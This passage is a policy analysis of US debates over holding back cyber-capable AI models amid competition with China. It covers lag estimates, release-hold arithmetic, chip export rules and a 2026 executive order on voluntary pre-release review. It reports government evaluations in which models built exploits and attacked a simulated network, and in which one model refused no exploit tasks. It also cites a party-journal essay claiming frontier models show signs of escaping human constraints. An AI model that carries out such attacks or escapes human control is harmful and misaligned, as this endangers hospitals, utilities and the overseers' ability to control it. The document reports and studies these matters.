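Some critics doubt that there is a decisive prize. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the writer Sebastian Mallaby argued that the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds it hard to call the contest a race. In an interview listed as Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he said American companies are pursuing AI that matches or exceeds human general intelligence, while China concentrates on practical uses and wide deployment.

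The plan itself supports part of Mallaby's case. It states that the bottleneck today is the "limited and slow adoption" of models, especially in large organizations, and not necessarily their supply. If a hospital chain takes two years to start using a new model, a month's wait at the beginning makes little difference.

Defenders of the race argument can reply that nobody can adopt a withheld model, and that foreign customers choosing a supplier this year may not wait. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS points out that Huawei often beat Western companies by bundling equipment, financing and support, so sales lost to a rival's complete package may be hard to win back. This reply has some force against long holds but is weak against short ones, because buyers of a national AI system spend longer than a month deciding and can start with the models already on sale. Chan's point is also less reassuring than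 it sounds. Chinese developers aiming only at useful products could still end up with a model that is very good at hacking, because both rely on the same skill at writing software.

Others accept the race but think that security is part of winning it. R Street Institute argues that victory depends on innovation being "resilient, trustworthy, and secure" as well as first or best. Janet Egan, also commenting for CNAS, compares AI to nuclear energy, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress. Egan notes that public support for AI is already fragile in polls, and fears that a large incident could stall innovation and damage American leadership. On this view, releasing a model could delay progress more than holding it back would have, if a disaster followed.

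The usual reply is to pursue speed and security together. R Street itself takes this position, calling cybersecurity, construction and innovation complementary goals to pursue "in tandem", and it doesn't propose making releases wait. Building a defense alongside a model is enough if defenders finish before attackers start using the model, but the slow patching after the launch of Mythos Preview suggests that they often won't. Egan's parallel has limits too, because nobody knows how large an AI-enabled attack would have to be to turn the public against the technology, and there has been no case on the scale of the nuclear accidents to learn from.

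The last objection to the race argument is that delaying the release of a dangerous model may protect the US lead, because a release can also help rivals. Anyone in China can download an open-weight model. Rivals can copy a closed model's abilities more slowly through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some Chinese labs appear to do this with American models without permission, according to an interview summary, Video Highlight's *The U.S. and China Are Not In An A.I. Race*. A hacker working for a foreign government may also open an account under a false name.

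This fits what officials have said they want. In Paris, Vance promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". The plan also raises concerns about theft, and Bullock agrees that AI companies can't yet protect their models' parameters from China. A hold would not prevent theft, but it would stop others from copying a model's outputs.

The administration could reply to this objection that the country is supposed to win by selling American AI around the world, and that customers who can't buy American will buy Chinese. It could add that a rival will soon have the same abilities anyway, as the plan predicts. But "soon" could still leave a few useful months, and the first reply applies mainly to ordinary customers, not to hackers who want the model for attacks. The objection therefore gives someone who fully accepts the race framing a reason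 to hold a model back from foreigners, or to let trusted American organizations have it first. It gives much less reason to wait until American hospitals have patched their systems, because the rival may have built its own model by then.

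## China's progress and the cost of waiting

Holding back a model stops protecting anyone once a Chinese developer releases one that is equally good, so the useful length of a hold depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. In January 2025 they suddenly looked close. On January 20, the day President Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called R1. It works through a problem step by step before answering, which few models then did well. R1 scores 139 on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced four weeks later, has the same score, but Epoch AI estimates that it took almost 90 times as many operations to train as R1.

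On January 27, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Members of Congress soon proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices. Trump had revoked the Biden order and signed its replacement before January 27, so alarm about R1 can't explain those decisions. The alarm probably did make the argument that the US was racing China more persuasive, starting with Vance's speech in Paris in February.

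China's main policy response to the opportunity came in August 2025, when the State Council, its cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan. The plan's headline targets are for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from factories and laboratories to public services. These targets fit Kyle Chan's view that China concentrates on wide deployment, but Chinese companies also kept building stronger models. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the best American ones. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that level.

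### How many months behind

Evaluators express the American lead in months by scoring a Chinese model and then looking up when American models reached the same score. Scoring is the hard part because a model can be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

CAISI uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. For its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) used 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

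DeepSeek's model scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model lagged by about eight months because the most similar American model, GPT-5, was about eight months old at the time.

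DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only two months. The company reported scores close to those of American models released that February and March, on benchmarks it had selected. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers couldn't have seen. On one set of unpublished abstract puzzles, DeepSeek's model scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, but their scores on competition mathematics were within a few points of each other.

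CAISI's estimate is the better guide, though its parent, the Commerce Department, has a stake in the answer. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. That statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the US lead is too small to survive a month's wait.

The gap looked smaller by the summer. Z.ai, another Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI didn't estimate the lag, but the release dates imply about six months overall and four in hacking.

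Epoch AI uses its own index and covers a longer period. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap is hard to measure precisely when scores are close. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145.3, while OpenAI's o3, from April, scored 146.8. But the margin of error on the Alibaba score runs from about 140 to 153, so it's unclear whether Alibaba had caught up with a five-month-old model or was still behind it. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so this is roughly, but not exactly, a comparison of countries.

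Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, produced the widest disagreement. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington and a lead that China appeared to be "rapidly erasing". On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

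A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published a much weaker result for hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and had to build the most powerful exploit it could for each. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test was an attack on a simulated corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

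These results suggest that the adaptation buffer which began with Mythos Preview was still open in late July, three and a half months after Anthropic announced that model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the exploit benchmark, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57%. (The two reports give slightly different scores for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so the comparison is rough.)

The buffer may already be gone for weaker targets. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. Real networks would be harder to attack because the simulation had no active defenders, but many clinics and small utilities have few defenders. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by July 27. After that, holding back an American model could protect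 such places only from attacks that Kimi K3 couldn't carry out.

In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote at the end of November that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Amodei runs one of the competing companies and did not explain how he reached this estimate, but it fits the government's measurements.

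Chinese developers lag partly because they are short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. A lab with less computing power can't run as many experiments, so it finds improvements more slowly even if its researchers are just as good.

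### A worked example

Suppose the best American models are 180 days ahead, roughly the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2. If the leading American labs stopped all work for *h* days while Chinese labs carried on, they would lose *h*/180 of the lead. A 14-day stop would shrink the lead by 8%, a 30-day stop by 17% and a 90-day stop by 50%. People tend to have these large losses in mind when they say the country can't wait.

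However, a release hold doesn't stop all work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that a mandatory wait can block outside use of a model, its use inside the company, or the training of later versions. The cost depends mostly on which of these a law blocks.

If an American lab finishes a new model every 60 days and a law delays each public release by 30 days, the models finished on days 0, 60 and 120 reach the public on days 30, 90 and 150. If Chinese labs match each model 180 days after the American lab finishes it, they do so on days 180, 240 and 300. The public then has each American model for 150 days before a Chinese equivalent exists, instead of 180, while the lead inside the lab is still 180 days.

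The delays from these holds don't accumulate, because each hold runs while the lab works on its next model. After six models the holds total 180 days, as long as the entire lead, but customers are still only 30 days behind the lab. If the lab instead stopped all work for 30 days after each model, its seventh model would arrive on day 540 rather than day 360, a 180-day delay that would erase the lead.

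The example leaves out two opposing effects. The American lab would lose sales, but Chinese labs that copy its models' outputs would also be delayed. Nobody seems to have measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. CAISI's chart of the American lead compares publicly released models, so a 30-day hold would also make the official lead look a month shorter, even if the actual lead had not changed.

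A law that blocked internal use would delay AI progress much more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait for every new model delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

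Both totals are more than twice the length of a single wait, presumably because each late model delays the next. But they are far shorter than all the waits combined. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

### Why six weeks can cost three days

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of Anthropic's work had stopped for 42 days, the delay would have used up 23% of a 180-day lead.

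Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a much smaller estimate from the AI Futures Project's model, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep testing training methods on smaller models, and its existing models can keep writing code and helping with experiments. The January run can then use what they have learned since November, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. annawang calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang" and cites it as a reason a compulsory wait should not block training.

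Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Anthropic may well release its next model weeks later than it otherwise would have, and lose sales as a result. But when AI becomes dangerous depends on the whole course of research, and one training run is only one step in it.

| What waits | Length of wait | Estimated delay to AI progress | Delay as a share of a 180-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
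| All work, once | 14 days | 14 days | 8% |
| All work, once | 30 days | 30 days | 17% |
| All work, once | 90 days | 90 days | 50% |
| Public release of every model | 30 days each | None directly | 0% |
| Research use of every new model (Gould and Bostock) | 14 days each | 37 days | 21% |
| Research use of every new model (Gould and Bostock) | 60 days each | 126 days | 70% |
| One pre-training run (Lifland) | At least 42 days | 2 to 3 days | 1% to 2% |

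The simulated rows are much less certain than the arithmetic above them. They concern future milestones in a world where AI does most AI research, and Lifland describes similar results as medians of very wide ranges. The percentages also assume that Chinese labs keep to their own schedule. Still, the ordering is probably right, and an ordinary release hold is among the delays that reduce the US lead least.

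The lead also limits how long a hold can help defenders. If Chinese labs are four months behind in hacking ability, a hold could give defenders up to about four months. That is longer than the median patching time of 43 days, but probably too short to replace a hospital's unsupported devices.

### Would China slow down too?

Chinese law already requires a form of preclearance, so it does not support another assumption of the race argument, that China will not slow down. Under generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials review the service before it launches. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only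 on August 31, after receiving approval. That wait of more than five months was nearly as long as the lead in the worked example.

The Chinese review has little to do with cyber readiness. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Most of the others also concern what a chatbot says, such as discriminatory or commercially unlawful answers. Models released under this system will help with hacking. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks and it refused none of them, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

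The rules also apply only to services offered to people in mainland China and exempt research and internal use, so a company can keep training models while it waits for officials to review a release. Chinese labs stayed within about seven months of American ones, on average, under this system. This is decent evidence that a country can review models before release and remain competitive, though Chinese labs might have been closer without the review.

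Beijing's language about more serious dangers changed in November 2026. On November 3, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

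An essay in a party journal can signal where policy is going, but it doesn't require Moonshot or DeepSeek to delay anything, and the promised laws could again deal mostly with content. The evidence so far shows that Chinese officials are willing to hold back products for their own reasons and have begun to publicly discuss losing control of AI, but it doesn't show that they would match an American delay.

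People who want to slow AI disagree about whether America should slow down first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but supports coordination with China on safety and welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, and so will require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

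That signal would work only if Chinese officials believed it, and some Chinese observers doubt American motives. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for the major labs to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to the company's reported filing, days earlier, for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. A delay ordered by the American government would be harder to dismiss as marketing, but Chinese officials might still suspect that the labs were racing ahead in private, as they would be if the order delayed only public release.

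### Selling chips to the rival

A shortage of advanced chips could also slow China's labs, even if Beijing doesn't choose to slow down. The US government has more control over China's chip supply than over Beijing's decisions, so US export policy is a good test of how much officials value the lead. If they thought every month of it mattered, they would presumably not sell China chips that would help it catch up.

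The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip exports to China since 2025. In April of that year the administration required a license to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In July it agreed to allow the sales, and it then arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25% going to the government. A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026 formalized this change. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commerce Department would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse. The rule required sellers to certify that American buyers had enough chips, have the chips independently tested in the United States and guard against misuse by remote customers.

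The Commerce Department probably created a second opening by accident when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described the resulting question of whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's newest chips without a license. On May 31, 2026, the department issued guidance that companies with a Chinese parent need a license wherever they are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this requirement dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed. If subsidiaries did get chips this way, it was because companies misread the rules, deliberately or not, for a year before officials corrected them.

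The US then restricted Chinese labs' ability to rent American chips in other countries' data centers, which had let them use the chips without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires data centers to get a license before using advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop Chinese customers from getting around existing limits by renting. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is unusual because BIS normally writes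 export controls.

Officials defended the earlier sales by arguing that when Chinese labs depend on American chips, American companies gain revenue and Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers. Selling a good chip while withholding the best might therefore protect the lead in the long run. Vance and Kratsios used similar reasoning when they argued for exporting American AI to the rest of the world. The argument is reasonable, but it accepts a smaller lead now in return for other benefits. Someone who accepts that trade for chip sales can't reject a 30-day hold merely because it might shorten the lead. They would have to argue that the protection the hold provides is worth less than the benefits of the chip sales.

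This inconsistency weakens the claim that the race left officials no choice about holds, but it doesn't show as clearly that a hold was politically easy. A large company lobbies for chip sales, while a hold would reduce sales at the largest AI companies. A president can also cite the US lead as a reason to reject one policy and ignore it when deciding on another.

The chip rules may affect the American lead more than a short hold would. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access to Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted by *The Business Times* in November 2026. The company has an interest in describing the rule as damaging, and it may find other suppliers. But if the delay is even half as long as Moonshot expects, the November rule could add more time to the lead than American labs would lose by stopping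 all work for a month.

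## The June 2026 order on voluntary review before release

The AI Action Plan left developers to decide when to release their models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, and within a month White House officials were discussing whether the government should have a say in such decisions.

### How Anthropic's own hold worked

Only organizations that Anthropic had approved could use Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, though Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits to cover their use. It also committed $4 million to open-source security organizations, which looks small beside the credits, given that fixing flaws turned out to be much slower than finding them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*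 points out that Anthropic published 244 pages on the model's abilities and risks, which it had never done before for a model it wasn't selling.

After the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then-Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting, and federal agencies rushed to get access to the model, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. OpenAI soon previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, to its own selected group. Two leading labs were therefore restricting their best hacking models, though no law required them to.

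Anthropic's hold lasted nine weeks. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. Organizations that already had Mythos Preview got a separate model, Claude Mythos 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic ended the hold because it had built safeguards it trusted, as it had said it would. The decision did not depend on how secure other people's software was, and in May most of the serious bugs Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched. Three days after the release, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take both new models offline.

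### "Just like an FDA drug"

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, met technology companies and their trade groups to discuss Mythos Preview and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan under discussion there, in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI systems before federal, state and local governments deployed them. The plan would have restricted only government use of the models. Officials disagreed about going further. Economic and technology policy officials worried about complicating deployments, while national security officials worried about a major attack.

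Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went much further on May 6. He said on Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order under which companies would release potentially dangerous models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Taken literally, this is preclearance, even though the administration was committed to acceleration.

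Even Hassett's version would not have delayed releases until cyber defenses were ready. Hassett talked about testing models the way a drug regulator checks whether a drug is safe. A company could have satisfied such a regulator with good safeguards while hospitals remained as easy to attack as before.

The government also had few people to run such a system. CAISI had completed 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, with a staff of about 30. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, called CAISI "chronically underfunded" and wanted Congress to give it $50 million to $100 million a year. CAISI had received $30 million in total since 2024.

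By May 20 the idea had been scaled back to a voluntary scheme. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a draft order under which labs would share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. The leaked text was milder: it allowed for access of "up to" 90 days and said the section should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on May 21. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and thought it would get in the way, because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody".

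David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, had called Trump that morning. Officials had believed that Sacks supported the order. But the night before, he had begun to warn that voluntary review could one day become mandatory, and he told Trump that the measure would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China, according to press accounts summarized in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Sacks had also said on his podcast that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public.

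Sacks was right about Anthropic and OpenAI, but his argument depends on every future developer making the same choice. A company that was short of money or less worried could sell a comparable model as soon as it was ready. The draft order wouldn't have stopped it either, so Sacks's argument is a better objection to a mandatory scheme than to the voluntary one Trump was considering.

Accounts conflict over who else lobbied Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had both spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credited both men and Sacks with persuading the White House, helped by sympathetic officials in the vice president's office and in Hassett's own National Economic Council. Musk said this was false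 and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Nobody in these accounts disputes the call from Sacks.

Both the industry and Trump's political movement were divided over the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored voluntary vetting. Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged Trump days earlier to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Inside the administration, a faction that reportedly included Bessent wanted the order signed.

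This episode is the best evidence so far that the race with China made holds politically implausible, but the president may have had other motives. On the day he was due to sign a voluntary scheme, he rejected it and gave the American lead as his reason. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, China may have been the public justification for a decision he would have made anyway. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also reported another explanation, that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

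Trump then signed nearly the same text on June 2. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which cites two officials. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks took part in the final discussions and won agreement that the order should apply only to advanced models. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war". The American lead can't have changed much in 12 days. The race argument had shortened the review from 90 days to 30 but hadn't prevented it.

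### Clause by clause

Executive Order 14409 has five sections, and only the third covers the release of models. The first states the policy, beginning with a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. The second covers defending computer systems. The fourth directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, and the fifth contains standard but important legal terms.

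In section 2(d), the White House gave the Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and willing companies. Its staff would coordinate searches for flaws so that teams don't duplicate work. They would also check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. This is a sensible response to the backlog in the spring, when maintainers received more reports than they could handle. Axios quoted an industry source who asked what expertise the Treasury had, since CISA and NIST usually do such work. CSIS attributes the choice of the Treasury to Bessent's early involvement and the importance of protecting banks.

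Under section 3(a), agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials.

The new test measures hacking ability directly, unlike the computing threshold in Biden's order. It measures nothing else, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were only mediocre at hacking. Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can on a federal standard.

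The NSA is an intelligence agency. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing these models for two years, and it gives the Secretary of Commerce only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. CAISI announced new testing agreements in early May and was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order, according to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

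Section 3(b) gave the agencies the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The access comes with protections for the developer's secrets. The order sets no penalty for a developer that does none of this.

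The power to choose partners may be the most valuable one in the section. A security company that gets a covered model a month before its competitors can find flaws that those competitors can't. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the order, says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but officials who help select trusted partners will find it hard to avoid doing so.

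The fact sheet also contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The contrast is fair about legal force, since only Biden's order was compulsory. But Biden's reporting rules only required developers to answer questions, whereas a developer that takes part in the new framework hands over the model itself.

Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. This keeps officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but it doesn't stop them from using another law. Section 5(a) confirms that the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports against Anthropic. Tech Policy Press therefore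 goes a little too far when it describes the disclaimer as explicitly forbidding an "FDA for AI".

Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company that officials leave off the list of trusted partners can't sue under the order to be added, and a hospital can't sue under it to get the help that section 2 describes.

### Thirty days before what?

The 30-day period for government access in section 3(b)(ii) of the order runs before developers release a model "to other trusted partners". Many reports wrongly described it as 30 days before public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and the law firm Fenwick's client guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier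 Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) correctly explains that a narrower release to those partners comes next, with the broad public release later.

The May draft had the same sequence, and its clause, quoted in PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order*, differs from the signed one only in specifying 90 days instead of 30. Some companies had wanted 14 days, according to a CNN report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, so the final figure looks like a compromise.

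Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before the public got a model of the same class. If another developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners 63, the public would get the model on day 93. But the order sets no minimum for either stage. Because it says "up to 30 days," the government's access could last only a few hours. The developer could then release the model to the public the day after its partners got access, or skip the partners.

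The length of the window also determines how many models officials have to examine at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, if each review took the full 90 days, officials would have about six models under review at any time.

| Version | Government's access before partners | Public release, with 63 days for partners | Models under review at once, at six per quarter |
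|---|---|---|---|
| May draft | Up to 90 days | Day 153 | About 6 |
| Signed order | Up to 30 days | Day 93 | About 2 |
| What some companies wanted | 14 days | Day 77 | About 1 |

These are upper limits, since the table assumes that every model is covered, that every developer takes part, that reviews use all the time available, and that the companies' 14 days would have run at the same stage. The industry's objection to 90 days seems to have had some merit. If a lab finished a model every two months, the government would still have been reviewing one when the next was ready, and a lab that took part would have shipped later than a rival that didn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that this is a real drawback in a fast-moving race, but they think it is worth accepting.

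A shorter window may even have been better for security. While the government has exclusive access to a model, the companies that write the vulnerable software have to wait for it too. In Landolt and colleagues' model, defenders gain by getting a new AI model early, and companies defend most of the country's software. Government testers could pass on what they found through the clearinghouse, but there are few of them, and they don't know the code as well as the companies that wrote it. Cutting exclusive government access by 60 days could therefore let companies release patches up to 60 days sooner.

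The public argument was therefore about the less important number. Most of the fixing would happen while partners had the model, and neither the draft nor the order specified how long that period would be.

### Patching on a separate track

No version of the order made a release wait for cyber readiness. The draft's 90 days, the companies' 14 and the final order's 30 would each have ended whether or not any vulnerabilities had been fixed. The clearinghouse is meant to speed up patching and the framework to give defenders a head start, but no clause connects them. If the clearinghouse reported on day 29 that half the country's water utilities were still open to attack, its staff could only ask the developer for more time, because the order gives them no way to extend the wait.

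Section 2(c) comes closest to addressing local readiness. It directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This continues the AI Action Plan's policy of getting defenders to adopt AI, and improves on it because defenders might now receive a model before attackers do. The section doesn't provide the staff a small hospital would need to use one.

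The order also provides little money. The budget office was to find out whether existing federal grants could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", and the personnel office was to expand government hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The order doesn't mention grants for replacing hospitals' unsupported devices, which would have done more for readiness because detection was already the fast part of the process.

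The race argument can't directly explain why the signed order lacks a hold tied to readiness. Trump and Sacks objected to a voluntary preview with an end date, and the leaked draft shows no sign that officials had proposed anything stricter. Perhaps nobody proposed a stricter rule because everyone knew it would be rejected, which is what the thesis would predict. Officials may also never have considered making a release wait for patching.

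### A framework that nobody could read

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Concern about hacking had grown by then because AI agents had broken into real companies' systems in July.

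On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to see the document. In the fullest account, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that only companies at the meeting would receive the details. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle those details, so it was unclear how final the framework was. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together, with no single official in charge.

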